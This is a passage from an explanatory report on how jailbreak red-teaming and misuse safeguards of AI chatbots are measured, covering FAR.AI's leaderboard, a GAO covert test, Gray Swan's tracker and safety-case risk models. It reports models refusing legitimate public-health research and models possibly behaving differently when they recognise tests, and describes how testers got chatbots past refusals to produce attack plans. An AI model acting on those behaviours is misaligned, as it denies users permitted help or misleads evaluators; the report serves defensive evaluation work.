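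Participants soon learned to exploit the grader. Some got very long answers that scored points because of their length, and others changed the question until it was no longer harmful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading had been the weakest part of the system, rather than the classifiers. In their later automated tests, a model also had to confirm that each answer addressed the original harmful question.

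Timm and colleagues used three automated judges to score how fully an answer complied, how relevant it was to the original request and how many of the rubric's harmful points it contained. An answer counted only if it passed all three, and harmless background received no credit. This matters when a model gives safe partial answers, which may be long and on topic without helping an attacker.

People need to check the judges' decisions. Five members of FAR.AI's red team first labelled the same ten answers, discussed their disagreements and revised the labelling guidelines. They then divided 600 answers among themselves, and a second person also labelled a fifth of these. Their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Under the guidelines, tone did not matter. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it gave full instructions, even after an apology,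 but not if it opened cheerfully and then gave nothing useful. The labellers could tell whether an answer was specific, but they were not chemists or virologists, and the study did not check whether the instructions would work.

Grading errors can change a study's main result. If a judge misses a quarter of real successes, roughly the rate Timm and colleagues found for theirs, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 68%. In a study that counts an attack as successful only at 75% or above, it would be recorded as a failure. A developer can correct for this by having people read a sample of the answers the judge marked as failures, especially for attacks that scored just below the threshold.

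The developer also has to decide how much to tell testers about their answers. Clymer and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- Testers don't know the right answer and lose heavily for a wrong submission. This is the most realistic, since a novice who followed bad instructions would lose weeks.
- Testers don't know the right answer but can submit repeatedly and see their scores.
- Testers know the right answer from the start and have to get the model to produce it without supplying it themselves.

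Each arrangement makes the tester's task easier than the one above it, so a failed attack is more reassuring. The last arrangement is useful in repeated tests, where testers will have seen many of the answers before. Sharma and colleagues mostly allowed one retry after telling participants which answers had passed, which is more help than a real novice would get.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it is good for | What it can hide |
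|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Comparing two versions of a system on the same attacks | Whether one attack works on everything, and how many tries each request took |
| Number of universal jailbreaks | Finding weaknesses that would help with a whole project | The definition used, the number of attacks tried, and near-copies of a single weakness |
| Expert hours to the first universal jailbreak | Comparing the work needed with an attacker's time | Differences in skill, luck, and how easily others can copy the result |
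| Money spent | Comparing the price with an attacker's budget | The cost of tools and knowledge that testers already had |
| Quality of the help | Judging whether a jailbreak is worth anything to an attacker | How hard the jailbreak was to find |

An average success rate can hide an attack that works on every request. Suppose testers try each of ten attacks on the same ten requests in two systems, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed in each. In the first system, all ten attacks might get an answer to the same easy request. In the second, nine attacks might fail completely while the tenth gets all ten answers. Only the second system would let an attacker complete a project that needs all ten answers.

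Counting universal jailbreaks would distinguish these two systems, but researchers define the term differently. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that a computer, or a person with almost no effort, can apply to any question to get answers as good as those from unrestricted access. Timm and colleagues count an attack as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. An attack that gets somewhat vaguer answers to 80% of the requests could meet the second definition but not the first. It might still be enough for someone who can find the remaining 20% in a textbook. "No universal jailbreaks found" therefore means little unless the developer also states the definition, the number of requests and the answer quality it required.

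Hours of expert work are easier to compare with what an attacker can spend, but they vary even for a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute gave a figure of about five hours for one model on a narrow set of biological requests, and warned that results differ widely by subject, company and type of access. The hours are also hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues estimated theirs from usage logs and adjusted the estimate using participants' reports, which may have made it too high.

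A long search that finds no jailbreak sets only a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. Suppose a red team works for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, the result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled outsiders who each tried for an hour would together have about a 63% chance of finding one.

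Different measures can rank the same systems differently. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested had almost the same rate of serious weaknesses as the two-classifier system that followed. Testers took longer on average to find one in the exchange classifier than in the later system, where they needed 33 hours, so the exchange classifier looks stronger by that measure. But in the reward programme, testers found a universal jailbreak only for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Both systems had so few weaknesses that chance could explain both differences.

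Clymer and colleagues draw a curve for each tester rather than relying on a single number. The curve shows how many requests the tester has fulfilled after each hour of work, with answers graded from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. It therefore shows how long the first answer took and whether the rest followed easily. Developers also need results in this form to estimate risk.

The quality of the help a model gives is the measure closest to actual harm, and the hardest to obtain. Some jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, though Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. A developer can check for the effect by using the jailbreak on difficult but harmless questions with known answers. This test shows whether the model still reasons well, but not whether a novice could use its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people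 with and without a model, which could help show whether novices benefit but would be much more expensive.

### Measuring overblocking

A system can do well against a red team by refusing too many requests, so the developer also has to test how the same version of the system, at the same thresholds, handles legitimate ones.

A random sample of ordinary conversations shows what most users will experience, but it can miss the people whose harmless requests are refused most often. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from a toxicologist. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five of them, and a filter that refused all five would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested harmless chemistry questions from public chatbot conversations and from two science exams. Exam questions are easy to collect, but most toxicologists word their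 questions differently.

A better set would come from people who do sensitive work, such as emergency doctors, pesticide inspectors and staff who investigate weapons programmes. Each could contribute questions close to those on the harmful list. If the system refuses none of 500 questions, the developer can be fairly confident that the true refusal rate is below about 0.6%. The developer can't conclude much about any one profession unless it supplied a good share of the 500.

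The developer should run each question with and without the new safeguards and compare the number of refusals, because the model may already refuse some questions on its own. It should also count answers that leave out what the user needed, as when a doctor asks for the dose of an antidote and receives only general advice about poisoning. A rubric works here too if it lists what a helpful answer should contain. For AI agents, the share of tasks users can finish is more informative than the share of messages the filter blocks.

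### Common faults and their signs

Many faults in a test make safeguards look stronger than they are. Readers can detect them only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. NIST suggests recording the red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, and what the testers thought of the outcome.

**Safeguards tuned to the test.** If developers train a filter on the attacks they later use to test it, the test mostly measures how well the filter remembers those attacks. The usual sign is that the filter stops a much larger share of familiar attacks than of new ones. If it stops 99% of attacks it met in training and 80% of others, the 80% is the better guide to how it would perform against a new attacker. For testing, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Clymer and colleagues also propose hiding the list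 of test requests from the people who build the safeguards, and letting them learn from the red team's attacks only through the same repair process that will run after release.

Signs of weak attackers include testers who all try the same few ideas, stop early or have never broken a comparable system. A developer can check a team by giving it an older version with a known weakness. If nobody finds it, the team's failure to break the new version is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The official testers may also have been too weak if outsiders succeed where they failed, as happened with one of Anthropic's later designs. Automated attacks can be weak too. Timm and colleagues used attacks fixed in advance and left out methods that adjust to the model's replies, which can be more effective against well-defended systems but cost much more to run.

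**Single-turn tests are a poor fit for products that act over many steps.** Timm and colleagues sent each attack as one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave the models no tools. This is a reasonable way to compare chat models, but it is poor evidence about a coding agent that can read files, run programs and work for hours. If a report on an agent counts refused messages, the developer has probably tested the wrong thing. Testers should instead try to complete a whole harmful task in an isolated environment, with the tools and memory that customers will have. They should be free to spread the work over several sessions.

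**The tested version may differ from the released one.** The obvious sign is mismatched version numbers, thresholds or dates. A report may also take its security result from one version and its refusal rate from another, which is harder to notice. For example, quoting the 0.38-point rise in refusals alongside the results of Anthropic's first red-team programme would mix two versions of its classifiers. After release, a few testers with ordinary accounts can repeat the most successful attacks to check that the product responds as the test version did.

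**Models that notice the test.** A safety case for misuse safeguards has to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as with real users. Clymer and colleagues considered this a safe assumption in 2025, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The assumption is less safe now that models recognise tests more often. A model that recognises a test might refuse more than usual, or it might help because it infers that the danger isn't real, so the test could overstate or understate how well the safeguards work. Signs include remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, and different refusal rates for the same request in an obvious test and a realistic conversation. A developer can look for both by placing test requests inside conversations that resemble real traffic. Finding neither is weak reassurance, since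 a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

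## What tests have found and how to read them

In July 2026, FAR.AI released its AI Security Leaderboard, which compares how well leading models from four companies withstand the same jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Running all 1,500 on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Combinations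 that worked on at least half of the requests in a domain went on to 24 new ones in that domain, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the domain's full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
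|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly did better in the domains where random search had already succeeded. A random test that takes little effort therefore seems to be a good way to find out which domains a company has neglected. This pattern comes only from Grok and Gemini, so it doesn't indicate whether an expert with more time could have broken the other two models.

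The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), emphasises the difference in cost. The estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, tests each combination on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 more and stops at the first success. They include the price of the queries but not of building the tools. They also depend heavily on the attacker's procedure: without the quick first test, finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Gemini would cost about $6,200 instead of $581. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. The $14,200 is a lower limit only for this search method, and someone with a better one might spend less.

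The researchers fixed all the attacks in advance, so the test did not cover attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires safeguards to stop every known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds tested from reliably getting usable help with the weapons and cyberattacks the standard covers. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have little excuse for failing, because the necessary defences are public and some companies already use them. They also stress that a model can pass and still be insecure.

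The standard covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. That is a serious omission for a company deciding how strict to be. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with US public-health researchers' work during a hantavirus outbreak.

### What no successes in 1,000 tries can rule out

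If 0.3% of the combinations in FAR.AI's pool worked against Claude Fable 5, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random without finding one that worked would be about 5% (0.997 to the power of 1,000). A higher share would make a result of zero even less likely, so the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the pool works. A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the number of tries.

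This rate is low, but the pool is very large. If it holds 100 million combinations, 0.3% of them is 300,000. An attacker drawing at random would need about 330 tries on average to find one of these, and a program can make that many quickly.

The 500 expert combinations can't be added to the 1,000 because the red-teamer did not choose them at random. But the same 500 broke Grok hundreds of times, so their failure against Claude and GPT was not due to weak attacks. The researchers also ran their first tests of Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, and still found no jailbreak that lasted to the end.

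The 0.3% limit applies only to this pool, to the versions available in mid-July and to success as FAR.AI measured it. A new technique could work on most requests the day someone thinks of it, and no number of failed draws from this pool would have made that less likely.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

On the 600 answers that people also labelled, FAR.AI's automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If *t* is the true success rate and *m* the measured one, then:

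*m* = 0.764*t* + 0.023(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives (*m* − 0.023) / 0.741. An attack with a measured rate of 60% would have a true rate of about 78%, so the study would have recorded it as a failure even though it passed FAR.AI's 75% threshold. An attack would need a true rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

The size of the correction depends on the domain.

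| Domain | Real successes missed | Failures wrongly flagged | True rate behind a measured 60% | Expected score of an attack that always works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | 90% | 67% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | 82% | 73% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 77% | 77% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 71% | 81% |
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 68% | 89% |

The biology row matters most. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but if the judges really miss a third of successes, even an attack that worked every time would usually score below 75%. The lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok is therefore much weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it seems.

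These corrections are rough because each miss rate is estimated from about 40 to 60 real successes. The rate for biology could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%. The judges also seem to miss more successes for some attacks than for others. Ten of the expert's combinations passed the 75% line in biology on the older Grok 4.3, which would be very unlikely if the judges missed a third of the successes of every attack. None of them passed on Grok 4.5. Since the judges were the same for both versions, SpaceXAI probably improved its biology safeguards between them. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

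The human labels also have a weakness. In the first round, the judges appeared to miss 28.5% of successes. The researchers then had people recheck every answer on which the judges and the labeller disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts, and the figure fell to 23.6%. This second round could only make the judges look better, because it left out the answers on which the judges and the labeller agreed.

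It is unknown how often the judges would miss a successful attack on Claude or GPT, because the 200 sampled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no confirmed successes. All 246 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the companies. The judges recognised about three-quarters of the successes on Grok and Gemini, and they would have to overlook nearly every success on Claude or GPT to hide a similar weakness.

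### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had people pose as ordinary customers and keep trying until they had an attack plan. It released its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators chose four widely used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which a bomb would cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid that would do economic damage.

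All four chatbots refused at first, but investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the refusals and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. The companies' other safeguards seem to have done little to stop them. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

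GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable". Its investigators had assembled them from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked them by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an interview covered by FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The plans also contained mistakes. One proposed a date when no event was scheduled, some maps were wrong, and some answers ignored physical barriers. GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. "Viable" therefore means that experts thought the main steps could work, not that a person with no experience could have carried them out.

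The investigators tested older versions than FAR.AI did. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer products available in spring 2026. Some of these names cover several releases, so they don't identify exactly what the investigators used. The type of account may also have mattered. SpaceXAI told GAO that it varies its moderation, and that paid US accounts like the investigators' carry less risk than free or foreign ones. If so, an attacker with a free account might have met stricter safeguards, though a paid account is not hard to get.

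GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results can't be used to compare platforms. Even if the four tests were independent draws from a larger group, four successes out of four would only rule out a success rate below about 47%, at 95% confidence. The tests do show that the safeguards of four major products could fail against ordinary-looking customers, because one failure per product is enough to prove that.

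The test can't show how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not measured what its investigators could have found without AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also added their own knowledge, so the plans weren't the chatbots' work alone. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from the rest.

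### Why one bad answer in a hundred can be enough

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test. By FedScoop's account, it concluded that three had fallen short of its policies. That is less than 1%, though OpenAI may define a harmful answer more narrowly than GAO does. GAO's investigators still got what they wanted. Safeguards can fail on a small share of messages and still fail completely to stop an attacker, who can ignore the refusals and keep the few useful answers.

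OpenAI then sent the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, its newer model, which refused the ones that had led to the three bad answers. IBTimes UK notes that Astra generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives, and that nobody outside the company had verified this. The replay is a useful check that OpenAI had fixed those failures. It probably overstates the improvement, though, because the investigators wrote their requests in response to what the old model did, and would have tried something else when Astra refused.

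Developers' own figures often have this problem. Those in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, are much more informative if people devised new attacks for the new version.

GAO obtained explosives or grid plans from Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's models in any domain. These results are compatible because the two tests used different model versions and different tasks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal only if one fixed attack worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. GAO's investigators could change their approach after every refusal and needed only enough answers for one plan. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still give a plan to someone who keeps trying.

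### Two indices from December 2026

On 1 December 2026, two organisations launched public measurements that they plan to keep up to date. One is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). For now, it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, child abuse and offensive hacking.

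The index's single score doesn't show how often a model refuses harmful requests or how often it answers harmless ones. It averages the two rates, with more weight on refusals, and the choice of weight can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much, B scores 92 and A scores 89. If they count four times as much, A scores 93 and B scores 91. Anyone choosing a model should look at the two rates separately.

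The index also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters these use, but runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers. This fairly reflects what an attacker can get from each kind of model. But if a company hosts an open-weight model behind its own filters, the finished product should perform better than the model's score.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, is closer to a red-team test. Gray Swan collects jailbreaks through public competitions and uses them to measure the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The tracker gives this rate for 54 models. The table shows the rates for three models released in or shortly before November 2026, along with the calculated number of independent attempts that would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success.

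| Model | Chemical weapons: success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological weapons: success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 49 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

Here, a success means one harmful answer, which is far less than a universal jailbreak. A real service might also close the attacker's account long before the 49th attempt. Still, the rates are high enough that developers can't rely on the model and its filters to stop every request from someone who keeps trying. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, likewise reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

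Attempts are not really independent, and results from Gray Swan's competitions suggest that skill matters a great deal. One set of totals on the tracker covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, an average of over 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some participants presumably gave up early. Even so, a small group of capable or persistent attackers seems to account for most of the successes, so an average rate overstates the danger from a casual user and understates it from a good jailbreaker.

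Both organisations have business ties to the industry they measure. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it had developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) acknowledges that it carries out private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full control of the findings. Gray Swan developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. This does not seem to have helped NVIDIA's results, as its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. The hardest to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%.

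### Stronger safeguards and determined attackers

Results like these support the conclusions that safeguards have become much stronger where developers invest in them and that every system can still be defeated with enough effort. Neither conclusion is precise enough to establish whether a particular model is safe.

The clearest sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. This is only one pair of models, in the domain where companies have worked hardest, and search times vary a lot with luck and with who is searching. But chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the result fits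 the wide gap that FAR.AI found between companies.

None of these tests measured how much a company had spent on safeguards, so the role of investment is an inference, though a reasonable one. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models held out, had been improving layered defences in their products since mid-2025. Grok 4.5's safeguards were better than the earlier version's in biology but not in the other domains, which also counts against the idea that safeguards improve by themselves as models become more capable.

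The UK institute's record is the best evidence for the second conclusion, since its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. In a letter to GAO covered by WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system.

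But "enough effort" can mean anything from five messages to months of work by specialists, and a safeguard that raises the effort required from the first to the second prevents a lot of misuse. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop most people who act on impulse, but it would hardly delay a state programme or a well-funded criminal group. It is therefore useful to compare the effort needed to break a system with the effort that attackers in the threat profile can make. Developers also have to allow for attackers who buy a working jailbreak, because they need money but no skill.

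Attackers can also choose among models. If Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,200 to break and Grok 4.5 costs $58, a person who wants help that both could give will use Grok. Anthropic's safeguards then mainly protect against misuse that needs something only Claude can do. Public safety depends largely on the weakest safeguards among the models capable enough to help. In July 2026, two of the four companies that FAR.AI tested had not yet blocked attacks that the other two could already stop.

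## From test results to a release decision

A red team may report that it needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, or that 3% of its attacks got a harmful answer, but neither figure is enough to decide whether to release the model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* splits the problem into two questions: how to measure the strength of safeguards, and how strong they must be for a given level of risk. A developer can answer both in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear power and other hazardous industries have used safety cases for decades.

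*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer uses the results of capability tests to argue that the model is not capable enough to give dangerous help. If the tests show that it is, the developer has to argue from the model's safeguards instead. This is harder, because the developer must show how much the safeguards slow attackers down, that this is enough, and that both will remain true after release.

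Clymer and colleagues wrote out an example of the second kind in May 2025. In it, a hypothetical developer hosts an assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### The claims and their evidence

The top claim, which the other claims support, is that the assistant does not raise the risk from a certain class of harms above a limit. The developer might state this limit as expected deaths or financial damage per year. Clymer and colleagues suggest starting from the developer's existing risk categories and setting the limit so that the guarded model is about as risky as an unguarded model from a lower category.

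| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model could push risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices along one known route | Experts' judgement of the capability tests |
| The test requests match what people on that route would ask | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones | A list of the differences, with reasons why none of them flatters the result |
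| Testers are more skilled than the attackers, as well equipped and keen to succeed | Their records, resources and pay |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons to think it would not or could not fake its behaviour |
| The test does not overstate the time attackers lose to account bans | A separate test, which experts adjust for illegal methods |
| The risk model does not understate today's risk, or how fast risk would rise if the safeguards failed | Expert judgement of its assumptions and inputs |
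| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written procedures |
| The estimated risk one month ahead is below the limit | The result of the risk model |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer find its weakest part. In this example, much depends on the first claim. If the model also helps trained chemists, or if novices could use a second route, the top claim could be false even if the rest of the evidence is correct. The first claim, like several others, is supported only by expert judgement.

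The claims about making repairs and keeping safeguards in place are promises about the developer's own conduct. A written procedure is weak evidence for them, since companies have loosened their policies under competitive pressure. A record of how quickly the developer repaired earlier jailbreaks would be stronger evidence. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers hold practice drills before release.

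### Turning evasion time into risk

Clymer and colleagues connect the red team's results to the limit with what they call an uplift model. It calculates the yearly risk *R* as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people invest, so the integral is the average chance of success. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* with no model.

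Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making attackers spend time on evasion. Suppose an attacker makes one request a day, so 45 requests to an unguarded model take 45 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 45 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 45 without safeguards. The red team measures this additional time for any number of requests.

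In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack. Half of them give up after 30 days, 30% after 90 days and 20% after 180 days. Using the model without safeguards, they have no chance of success by day 15 and a 0.3% chance by day 45. Evading the safeguards doubles the time they need to reach the same chance of success.

| | 10 people stop at 30 days | 6 people stop at 90 days | 4 people stop at 180 days | Expected successes a year |
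|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.026 |
| Unguarded model | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Safeguarded model | 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.058 |

For the safeguarded model, six people with a 0.3% chance of success and four with a 1% chance give 0.058 expected successes a year. Compared with having no model, the unguarded model adds 0.164 expected successes a year, or about one every six years, while the safeguarded model adds 0.032, or about one every 31 years. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the safeguards would reduce the expected added damage from $164 million a year to $32 million. The attack is still possible with the safeguards, but more people give up before they succeed.

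One of the paper's formulas needs correcting. The equation for risk with no model uses the success curve of the unguarded model instead of the separate curve the paper defines for people without a model. As printed, the equation would give an uplift in this example of 0.058 − 0.19, or −0.132, which would mean that releasing the safeguarded model prevents attacks.

In the example, the safeguards remove about 80% of the uplift, regardless of the number of attempts or the damage from each. Those two inputs are among the hardest to estimate, so the model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether the remaining risk is below a limit.

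The result is very sensitive to the red team's estimate of evasion time. The next table varies only that estimate, on the assumption that the chance of success rises linearly between the points given above.

| Effect of the safeguards on an attacker | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.164 |
| Ten days lost once, then no further delay | 0.165 | 0.139 |
| Everything takes 1.5 times as long | 0.102 | 0.076 |
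| Everything takes twice as long | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| Everything takes three times as long | 0.027 | 0.001 |

If the true multiplier is 1.5 instead of 2, the uplift is more than twice the original estimate. The second row is a universal jailbreak that takes ten days to find and then works on every request. It leaves about 85% of the uplift that the model would provide without safeguards. The time to the first jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to risk unless the developer also knows how much work each later request takes.

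The estimate of what the unguarded model can do matters just as much. If its users had a 2% chance of success at 90 days instead of 1%, the safeguarded model's uplift would rise from 0.032 to 0.072. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing those two rates, but the laboratory trial of novices had 153 people in total. Developers will therefore have to rely on expert estimates for this part of the curve.

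Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, but a capable assistant might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If it raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, the uplift in the example would nearly double, to 0.061.

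The calculation also assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes, so it can wrongly give a negative uplift when safeguards are very strong. If everything in the example took four times as long, the uplift would be −0.011, because attackers are assumed to keep using the assistant even when they would do better without it. A developer can fix this by using the chance of success with no model as a minimum. Otherwise, a negative result for patient attackers could offset a positive one for others.

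### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the worst case after release, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers start at random times and at first progress slowly because of the safeguards. When the jailbreak appears, each attacker moves to the point where a user of the unguarded model would have the same chance of success, then continues at that user's pace.

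The yearly risk, averaged over many runs, passed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access, so it would act in time.

The three months come from illustrative inputs, so a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own inputs. The developer's month begins only when the developer notices the rising risk. If attackers share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks, only about three weeks remain before the risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep a red team searching for jailbreaks throughout the deployment, pay for reports of jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

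The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack. This assumption is doubtful if news of the jailbreak spreads widely.

The argument works for attacks that take months and need many answers along the way. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if someone can do serious harm within days, and they leave such cases to later research. Cyberattacks are one example. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to take control within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break into a test version of a browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. An attacker who got that much help could finish long before a one-month deadline, and perhaps before a daily repair.

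Fixing a safeguard after someone breaks it is also too late when a single answer is enough to do harm, as with abusive images. For such misuse, the developer needs safeguards that are hard to break even once, or it has to withhold the capability from most users.

### Leaving a margin and choosing what to do

Suppose the developer in the worked example sets its limit at 0.05 added successes a year, or one every 20 years. Its estimate of 0.032 is below that limit. But if the safeguards failed completely, the uplift would climb towards 0.164. A steady climb over six months would add 0.022 a month, so the uplift would reach 0.054 by the time a one-month repair was finished. At that rate, the developer would have to start at 0.028 or lower to allow for repair time alone, so it should not release this model as it stands.

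The margin of safety also has to allow for mistakes in the estimate. With a plausible error in evasion time alone, the true uplift could be 0.076. Another reason for a margin, from Stelling and colleagues, is that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. But if a developer doubles each of five inputs to be safe, and the inputs are multiplied together, the result is 32 times its best estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. It is probably better to make best estimates of the inputs and add one explicit margin to the result.

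If the risk is still too high, the developer can strengthen its safeguards. In the example, tripling the time needed instead of doubling it removes almost all the uplift. To achieve this, the developer may have to block more legitimate requests. It also has to repeat the red-team test, because the old results came from a weaker system.

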